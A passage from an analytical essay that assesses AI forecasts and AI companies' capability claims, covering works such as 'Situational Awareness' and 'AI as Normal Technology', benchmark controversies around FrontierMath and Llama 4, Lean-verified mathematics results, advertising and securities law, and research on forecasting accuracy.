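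"Situational Awareness" bases its forecast on measured trends in computing and an unmeasured comparison between AI models and schoolchildren. A critic can accept the trends and still doubt that the next 10,000-fold increase will have the same effect as the last one. The paper calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The phrase sounds bold but gives no odds, so Sherman Kent would have grouped it with "could" and "might".

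Others have since graded the essay. A scorecard from mid-2026 rated three of eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The predictions on track included the growth of computing power and the claim that AI would overtake college graduates at much office work by 2025 or 2026. Spending on data centres had exceeded his forecast. He was wrong that openly available models would fade as the leading companies kept their methods secret, since the best open models were only three to six months behind.

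That miss affects the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument, because he wanted the United States to protect AI secrets much as it protects military ones. If rivals can download something nearly as good a few months later, secrecy buys less time than he thought. One reader disagreed, and thought open models were still too far behind the leading ones to make an arms race less urgent. The scorecard also lists what would change each grade. For instance, the prediction graded wrong would count as open again if the gap widened to more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Aschenbrenner's essay would have been much stronger if he had said what would change his own predictions.

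Around the time the essay appeared, he founded an investment firm that bets on AI, which he disclosed on the essay's website. The firm now shares the essay's name. He has a clear financial reason to be careful about the demand for chips and electricity, because he loses money if he is badly wrong, but he also gains if other investors come to share his views. The firm can make money whenever companies spend heavily on AI, even if the spending never leads to superintelligence, so good returns would support his forecast of spending but provide hardly any evidence for the rest of his forecast.

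### What would count against "normal technology"?

Sceptics must meet the same standard. Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a recommendation. Their mechanism is a series of delays. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations learn to use them, which usually takes longest. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they rearranged their buildings to get the full benefit. In hospitals and power grids, where mistakes can kill people, caution and regulation should slow AI down further.

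Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of gradual change over decades is hard to test in 2026, and almost any news could fit it. For example, AI systems have solved problems that no human had solved, but they can fairly answer that a new ability is different from its widespread use.

"AI as Normal Technology" makes two specific predictions. It says AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction already looks doubtful, now that AI forecasters match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. The word "meaningfully" leaves some room for argument, and the paper sets no margin or date.

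Adoption has also been quick by some measures. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to the AI Futures Project. But customers may pay for AI long before they reorganise their work around it, so revenue is only a rough guide to how much the economy has changed. METR's estimate that AI has greatly sped up Anthropic's research is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it concerns a real organisation and not a test score. If that research soon runs into bottlenecks elsewhere, they will still have been right about what matters most.

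In a joint article in late 2025, they and several AI 2027 authors agreed that a strong form of AGI, if companies built and deployed it soon, would not be a normal technology. Their view therefore has a condition under which it fails, though it would be more useful with a number and a date. For example, it would be very hard to call AI a normal technology if American productivity grew by more than 4% a year, about twice its usual rate, for three years running before 2032.

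### Eighty-one papers

Four famous works may not be typical. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature. In September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that mentioned uncontrollable or rogue AI. They found 233 entries, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper to see how it defined AI and risk, how it dealt with time and probability, and what it assumed about the economy, materials and politics.

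Many authors defined dangerous AI by comparing it with humans. A considerable share tied the danger to consciousness, self-awareness or similar inner states, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Bareis and colleagues are right to object to this, but their objection doesn't apply to the strongest arguments, such as Carlsmith's and Yudkowsky and Soares's, which don't depend on machines being conscious.

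Probabilities were common and often had little support. One author put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5% and assumed that human-level AI would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. Two other authors calculated that AI agents built on language models could help reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Several papers relied on a survey in which experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061. In a later round of the survey, that date was 2047. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make guesses look scientific and give authority to the people who publish them.

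Their most striking finding is that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, data, electricity, investment or politics that any future AI depends on. In one exception, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that physical limits and falling returns to research would stop runaway growth.

This last criticism fits the journals better than the popular works. Almost half of the numerical predictions in AI 2027's first grading were about computing power, and Aschenbrenner wrote at length about chips and power stations. Bareis and colleagues excluded books, blogs and reports, where much of the debate takes place, and they ran their search before three of the four works above had appeared. They mostly describe their findings in phrases such as "a considerable proportion" and "almost no contribution", without counts, so another team that read the same 81 papers would find it hard to check whether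 it agreed.

### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the fullest case against such probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

A forecaster can estimate odds by counting similar cases, as a car insurer does with drivers. But AI has never wiped out a species like ours, and the nearest comparisons, such as extinct animals or the industrial revolution, are too different to base odds on.

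A forecaster can also calculate from a theory that has passed tests. Nobody has watched a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer as size increases. They use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

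That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely on AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters said practically zero.

A good record on other questions doesn't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably, using the Brier score, which one is better. That number is far too high for most purposes because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect them almost equally, and fewer than 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Looking only at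 rare events would take fewer still. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and those forecasts are right, the chance that none of the events happens is about 5%. But nobody has a list of 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, so their conclusion about track records still holds.

They suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, and there is little evidence that could correct them later. They mention that forecasters may also have reasons to guess too low, but set those aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible principle of government, but it has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high.

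The usual reply is that people who refuse to estimate still make a judgement. The AI 2027 team make this argument in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, though about the arrival of AGI, not extinction. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is in effect assuming that AGI is far away if they ignore it as too speculative, or that it may well be near if they avoid any long commitment because the future is so uncertain.

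The same reasoning applies to a government. Suppose a safety law would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster worth $100 trillion. As with the decision to delay Challenger, the law is worth its cost if the risk is above:

$10 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%

A government that rejects the law because of its cost is implicitly treating the risk as below 0.1%. The median expert and superforecaster in the tournament would both have supported the law. If it cost $1 trillion, the risk would have to be above 10% to justify it, and most people in both groups would have opposed it. So even very rough estimates can be good enough for deciding on cheap measures, though useless for expensive ones.

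The calculation needs other guesses too, such as the tenth. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the harder problem that AI can't cause a disaster unless people build it, and that companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A single probability of doom therefore mixes the danger with people's response to it, which is another reason to prefer conditional forecasts.

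Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should present 3% as a measurement, or multiply it by billions of lives and treat the result as sufficient reason to stop AI development. A government that restricts people owes them a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. But they also call such restrictions unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), which is a judgement of probability with no more of a track record than the ones they reject. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Another commenter pointed out that, given the uncertainty, the risk could also be high, and wanted those policies to work in that case too.

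The reply to them is also limited. It shows that a decision about cost and risk implies a threshold, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate, and governments can have reasons for a law that don't depend on the estimate. For example, an official could defend a rule that companies must report dangerous incidents, whether the listener puts the risk of extinction at 0.01% or 10%.

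## How well do AI companies' capability claims carry the markers?

Some of AI companies' claims describe what their systems can do now, such as a claim that a model solved a quarter of the problems in a mathematics test. Outsiders could check such a claim if they had the model, the test and enough computing power. Other claims are predictions, such as that AI will soon write nearly all software. Companies often put both kinds in the same announcement, where a good test score makes the prediction sound better supported than it is.

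The five markers apply to both kinds of claim, but they require different things.

| Marker | Claim about what a system does now | Claim about what AI will do |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and conditions | The exact version, the test and the computing time allowed | The event, its scope, a date and a probability |
| Mechanism | How the system got the result, and whether it could have seen the answers | The steps that lead there from today's systems |
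| Uncertainty | The margin of error, and the number of attempts behind the best score | A range, with reasons for its width |
| Updating rules | Public corrections and withdrawals | Results that would move the date earlier or later |
| Red-teaming | Outsiders who repeat the test | Outsiders who attack the forecast before the outcome is known |

AI companies' claims about current capabilities range from very poor on the markers to better than anything in the writing on AI risk. Their forecasts are weaker, and the best-known one lacked most of the markers.

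### The company that paid for the test

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it kept unpublished. News reports explained that this would stop AI companies from training on the problems. A month later, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25.2% of them. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI used the comparison in its marketing.

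Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the test's problems. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was holding back. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the launch in November but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

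More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and many did not know who was paying. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI as the funder or mentioning its access, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch had not told all of them.

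None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed, though only orally, not to train its models on the problems. But a company that can see the answers can use them in less obvious ways, such as choosing between two versions of a model. Readers in December 2024 needed to know about the access to judge how much the score meant.

Holding back 50 problems was a good remedy. A model that scored 25% on problems its maker had seen, but could solve only 10% of new ones, would get about five of the 50 right and have only about a 0.3% chance of getting 12 or more. However, Epoch was still finalizing this set when it published its explanation, after the o3 announcement.

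OpenAI also reported the score without clear conditions. The version of o3 that it released in April 2025 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it. That version differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI had probably allowed more computing time in its own test, and Epoch had since added problems. The lower score doesn't prove that the higher one was false, but a customer who expected the released model to solve a quarter of such problems would have been disappointed. Later models have far exceeded both scores, so OpenAI was right that AI was improving quickly at mathematics.

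### A leaderboard entry that nobody could download

Meta's claim about its Llama 4 models, released on 5 April 2025, had a similar problem. On the website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors choose the better of two anonymous answers to the same question, and their votes are converted into chess-style ratings. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) promoted the Maverick model partly by citing a rating of 1417, near the top of the site's rankings, for "an experimental chat version".

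People who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the experimental version, which Meta had adjusted to produce answers that people like. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from LMArena saying that Meta should have made this clearer and that LMArena was changing its rules. The public version came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

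In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". The label was accurate but easy to miss, like the footnote about early deaths in the reactor safety study. But Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, said when he left the company that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

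*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also privately tested 27 versions on LMArena in the run-up to the release. LMArena let a few companies test privately and publish only the scores they chose.

This inflates the winner's rating even if nobody cheats. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each rating up or down by 10 points. The highest of the 27 will then be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead predicts winning 53% of votes against a model that is in fact equally good. That is a small error, but it can change the order at the top of a close table. With three versions, the example limit Singh and colleagues suggest, the error falls to about 8 points. If the versions differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real, but readers can't tell how much without seeing the other scores. Singh and colleagues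 also want LMArena to publish every score permanently.

Companies also learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models that anyone can download together received about 30%. In their experiment, training a model on more of this data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company can therefore improve its rating without making its model better at anything else.

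Many of these researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating the leaderboard after their own model seemed to appear too rarely. They disclosed this and described their data and methods, so readers can check their work for bias. Readers could not do the same for Meta's score of 1417.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every step. The proof was about 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read.

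But nobody has to read them all. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, lists four questions to ask about a proof checked in Lean, especially one written by AI. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four.

1. Is the statement the right one? A person has to judge this. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already checked the statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
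2. Does the code compile, meaning that the computer can process all of it without errors? Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. Does the code prove that exact statement? Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them the same.
4. Is the proof valid? A fault in Lean could let a false proof through, and Lean has had such a fault before. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, all accepted the proof.

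Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) contains the results, his scripts and a dated log that includes the problems he ran into, so that anyone can repeat the work.

Anthropic gains a great deal from this proof, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. A sceptical reader with a large enough computer can run the checks. Forecasts can't be verified this way, and neither can most benchmark scores.

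The checks show that the theorem is true, but a claim about what Claude can do needs more evidence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. Outsiders mostly have to take Alpöge's word for how he and Claude divided the work. To estimate how often such a partnership succeeds, they would also need to know how many other famous problems Anthropic had tried. Still, one correct proof of this difficulty is enough to refute the view that AI could contribute only to easy mathematics.

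People can also be sure the hypothesis is true before they understand why. By 22 November, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 statements it did not prove.

### How much of a large release has anyone checked?

Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. By the next day it had withdrawn three over a sign error. The error broke the argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also corrected 14 others within 24 hours, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026).

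About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. But Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that for about 38 of them (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contained the model's claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved every main result, though readers could easily assume it did.

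By mid-November, nobody had systematically applied all four of Xena's tests to the release. Xena had no reason to expect failures, and anyone with the time and a powerful enough computer can run the tests.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%. That would be an excellent error rate if people had checked everything, but after one day it counted only the serious errors found so far. OpenAI still deserves credit for recording the withdrawals publicly and explaining the cause. It had also consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to release the results, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

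Readers can also estimate how often the model succeeded. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Knowing the number of attempts makes the achievement look smaller but much easier to believe. Meta's leaderboard score lacked that number.

### Developers who felt faster

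Companies also rely on what users and employees say about their products. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), tested whether programmers could tell how much AI was helping them. The researchers recruited 16 developers who knew their software projects well and randomly chose which of 246 real tasks they could use AI on.

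The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had reduced their time by 20%, but it had actually increased their time by 19%.

That result comes from developers using the AI tools of early 2025 on code they already knew very well, and it is a bad guide to the tools of late 2026. In a second trial, which METR began later in 2025, developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both estimates were so uncertain that AI might have made no difference. METR thought they probably understated the speedup, because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they might have to work without AI. By autumn 2026, METR thought AI was speeding up Anthropic's research substantially.

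The speed-ups have changed, but the first trial still gives a good reason to distrust people's impressions of them. Anthropic's staff may be right when they report working about four times as fast, since they use much better tools than METR's volunteers did in 2025. But their impressions are weaker evidence than measured times would be. A company could collect better evidence by choosing tasks at random for its staff to do without AI, though staff would lose more time this way as AI becomes more useful.

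### What a trend line is made of

Companies and their critics both predict dates by extending trends in past measurements. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Fabricio Costa (2026) set out to make such a forecast but decided that the measurements could not support it. He assembled a record of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and looked for the computing power used to train each one and its METR time horizon, here the length of task it completes half the time.

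Only seven systems had both an estimate of computing power and a METR time horizon. All 35 systems that anyone can download had the estimate, but none had a time horizon. METR had measured 26 of the 27 closed systems, which companies keep on their own computers, but 19 of the 27 had no estimate of computing power, including every closed system from 2026 in the record.

An executive who predicts that ten times as much computing power will produce AGI is relying on a relationship between computing power and capability. Outsiders don't have the data to check that relationship for the newest leading systems. The companies do, so their private forecasts may be better grounded than anything they have published, but readers can't give them credit for unpublished evidence.

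The measurements also come mostly from one source. Costa counted 71 results that could support a numerical forecast, and 52 of them (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa praises METR for documenting its limitations. But if METR's tasks suit AI systems better than ordinary work does, all 52 results will overstate how well those systems do ordinary work. More results from the same tasks would smooth the trend line without correcting that error.

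A change in the test can also move the forecast date. METR replaced the first version of its time-horizon test with a second, and Costa compared seven systems that had results on both. For every doubling on the old version, there were about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Suppose time horizons double every six months on the old test, and a forecaster expects some milestone after five more doublings. On each version of the test, the milestone is this far away:

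- Old test: 5 × 6 = 30 months
- New test: 5 × (6 / 1.206) ≈ 25 months

If both tests start from the same time horizon, the milestone has moved five months closer even though no AI system has changed. The conversion is based on only seven systems, so the answer on the new test could be anywhere from about 22 to 29 months.

This may partly explain why Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time in early 2026, from five and a half months to roughly four. If his earlier figure came from the old test, Costa's conversion alone would reduce it to about four and a half months, and new, more capable models would explain only the rest.

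Costa wants anyone who predicts a date to say exactly what they are predicting, which version of which test they used, and how they ran the AI system. They should also say which systems have all the necessary data, how far their sources depend on one another, and how they will score the method against later results. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because the best systems score close to the maximum, so anyone forecasting several years ahead will probably have to change tests.

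Costa chose the audit's 62 systems himself and lists four that he left out, so his percentages describe only the systems in his record. Another researcher might find more than seven systems with both numbers. But the record would have to be very different to support a forecast precise to the month.

### Who would write 90% of the code?

In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The forecast had a number and a deadline, which many executives' forecasts lack. But he gave no probability and didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

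Most listeners probably took Amodei to mean code in general. On that reading, the forecast had failed by September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that has AI models check its grades, marks the forecast as missed. But in October 2025, Amodei said it had come true at Anthropic and at some companies Anthropic worked with.

A year later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The grade therefore depends on the scope and the date.

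| Whose code? | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Missed | Nobody has a reliable count |
| Anthropic's | True, according to Amodei | True, according to the company's filing |

The fairest grade for Amodei's forecast is a miss, because a forecaster who leaves out the scope shouldn't get to choose it afterwards. But the forecast was more useful than it seemed in late 2025. Someone who had predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of a leading company's code within 18 months would have been right, and many programmers would have thought the prediction absurd. Readers who dismissed Amodei's forecast as hype were right to doubt his deadline, but wrong if they also decided that nothing of the kind would happen soon.

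The share of code also doesn't show how much of the work AI does. According to the same filing, engineers at Anthropic each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote 10% of that by hand, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as they contributed in total in 2024, which is hard to believe. If they wrote as much by hand as their whole 2024 output, Claude's share would be:

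1 − 1/45 ≈ 98%

So the true share is probably well above 90%, or the two figures count code differently. Neither figure measures how much Anthropic's software improved, and it almost certainly didn't improve 45-fold. AI systems can produce very long programs, and engineers now spend more of their time directing these systems and reviewing their work. Two lines that an engineer writes to fix a serious error may do more good than a thousand lines of generated code.

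A better forecast would have named a group of companies, defined a contribution as code that a project had accepted, and given a probability for each of several dates. It would also have specified what should happen to the forecast if AI had written only half the code by the first date.

### Two accounts of Google DeepMind's progress

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress in AI. Its evidence, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), was that an internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and more organizational investment.

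*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November 2026) reports an interview in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build its successors.

The October account is easy to reconcile with AI that writes most of the code. Suppose programming takes up 20% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole project then goes only about 1.2 times as fast:

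1 / (0.80 + 0.20/10) ≈ 1.22

The October account is harder to reconcile with the November one. AI's contribution may have grown within a few weeks. Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking of how often the company released models, while the index measured how good they were. Or the company may have used different standards for "significant" and "major". Each account could also serve the company's interests. The October one reassures people who fear that AI progress will run out of control, and the November one suggests to customers and investors that Google is pulling ahead.

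The October report deserves more weight because it includes measurements and another explanation for the one result that didn't fit. But outsiders can't inspect the index, and they don't know how the company would have interpreted a faster rise. Google DeepMind could settle much of the question by publishing the index up to the end of November and saying beforehand how large a change it would attribute to AI.

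### What the law lets companies say

American law is much more lenient toward vague boasts than toward precise claims. Courts use the word "puffery" for statements so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on them. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became misleading when the company used it alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough. The rival that sued still lost because it had not proved that the ads influenced customers.

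Meta's description of another Llama 4 model as "among the world's smartest" would probably count as puffery, while the rating of 1417 was a factual claim that somebody could show to be misleading. The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to be vague, which is the opposite of what the first marker requires. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, partly corrects this by requiring companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it in an advertisement.

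The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies' forecasts a separate protection, called a safe harbour. Investors usually can't win a lawsuit over a prediction that turns out wrong if the company identified it as a forward-looking statement and added meaningful cautions naming important factors that could change the result. Even without those cautions, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the prediction was false.

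A general warning that "actual results may vary" is unlikely to count as meaningful, for much the same reason that deleting it would change nothing. A company also shouldn't describe a problem as merely possible when it has already happened. In a 1996 case, a federal judge compared this to warning a hiker that there might be a ditch ahead while knowing that the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. Investors know the company least at that point, and it has the strongest reason to promise a lot. Some courts protect well-qualified forecasts in these offerings under an older doctrine, so a company preparing one can still make predictions, but at greater risk. The safe harbour also applies only to private lawsuits, not government cases, and only to statements about the future. Anthropic's figure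 for the code that Claude wrote in September describes the past. A company that lies about such a fact in a securities filing can face lawsuits and prosecution, which is a good reason to trust the filing more than a remark in an interview.

Regulators call false claims about using AI "AI washing". In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their data in an AI system to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had no such system. In 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand. The same year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)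 acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was only 53% accurate in an independent test on ordinary writing.

All three cases concern claims about what a product could do at the time, so regulators could compare each claim with a fact, such as how many purchases the software had completed. To punish a forecast, they would usually have to show that the speaker didn't believe it or had no reasonable basis for it, which requires evidence from inside the company.

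The FTC is now asking for such evidence from the largest AI developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

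A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that anyone has broken the law. But the documents could show what the companies' own tests had found when the companies told customers that their safeguards worked. Outsiders normally can't find this out.

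## Are forecasts that carry the markers more accurate?

Amodei's forecast about code lacked most of the markers, yet it came closer to the truth than many careful people expected. The most direct test of whether the markers go with accuracy would be to have judges who don't know the outcomes grade several hundred old claims on all five markers, then compare the grades with what happened. Nobody seems to have done this. The available evidence comes from comparing people who forecast in different ways, some of which resemble the markers.

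### Foxes and hedgehogs

In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock was struck by how fundamentally the views of respected analysts differed on the course of the Cold War (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He began to collect experts' predictions in a form he could score. Over about twenty years, he gathered roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics.

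Each question listed every possible outcome, such as a country's borders staying the same, expanding or contracting, so Tetlock could compare the experts with random guessing. The average expert did only a little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

Some experts were much better than others, and the difference had little to do with their qualifications. Tetlock used a questionnaire to sort them by how they thought. "Hedgehogs" explained most events with one big theory. "Foxes" drew on several ideas, qualified their conclusions and were more willing to admit mistakes. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range predictions about their own subjects.

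This is decent evidence for the markers of acknowledging uncertainty and updating. It casts some doubt on the marker about mechanisms, because hedgehogs could always offer a mechanism, and having one may have made them too confident.

When Tetlock published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so "long-term" mostly meant three to five years. The study therefore offers little evidence that experts can't predict anything more than five years ahead, though people often cite it for that claim. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that accuracy fell over longer periods, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed.

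### An experiment with thousands of forecasters

Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which university teams competed to predict world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some to receive training or to work in teams. Because of this random assignment, the project provides the best evidence that particular habits cause better forecasts.

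The training, which took about an hour, taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to watch for common errors of judgement. It improved their accuracy by roughly 10% over the following year. Volunteers in teams, who could question one another's reasoning, were about 23% more accurate than those working alone, according to Superforecasting, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner.

People who updated often, usually in small steps, also tended to be more accurate. They chose how often to update, so frequent updating may partly reflect greater effort. *Case Studies On Forecasting For Innovative Technologies* (2015) also found that frequent revisions improved forecasts about medical technology, though later forecasts are usually easier because less can still change.

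Precise numbers also improved accuracy. When Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded the project's forecasts to the few broad categories that intelligence agencies use, accuracy fell. It fell most for the best forecasters, so their finer distinctions evidently contained information.

The project called its most accurate volunteers superforecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a score of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for other participants', where lower is better. But superforecasters were a tiny fraction of people who had volunteered to forecast, and tournament questions are much tidier than most real problems. Most of the project's forecasts were also for events only one to six months ahead. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) adds that people who forecast very well in one field don't necessarily do so in another.

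### Old predictions of the year 2000

Many past technology forecasts can now be checked against what happened. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of past forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than others, and shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

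Mullins (2018), one of the team, later repeated the exercise for forecasts of ten years or more. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* checked 435 predictions from government, industry and research documents, most of them for the year 2000 or earlier. A prediction counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 35% of all the predictions succeeded, compared with 48% of those based on quantitative trends and 16% of those based on asking experts.

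That gap between trend lines and expert opinion may mostly reflect differences in authors and subjects rather than in method. All the expert forecasts came from a single document published in 1964, and the trend forecasts came from three documents with very different records. NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 68% right, while a United Nations study of farming got 20%.

Mullins found no difference in accuracy between ten-year forecasts and longer ones, but the scoring rule probably explains some of this. Under that rule, a 30-year forecast counted as successful even if it was off by nine years in either direction.

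Vague wording didn't reliably go with failure either. Analysts had to interpret heavily when judging 8% of the predictions in the 1964 document, whose forecasts did badly overall, and 14% of those in another NASA document, whose forecasts did better than average. The analysts had already removed predictions that were too vague to check, so the study can't show how vague claims do in general. Muehlhauser, who commissioned it, thought he learned very little from such studies, partly because hardly any of the original forecasters had stated probabilities.

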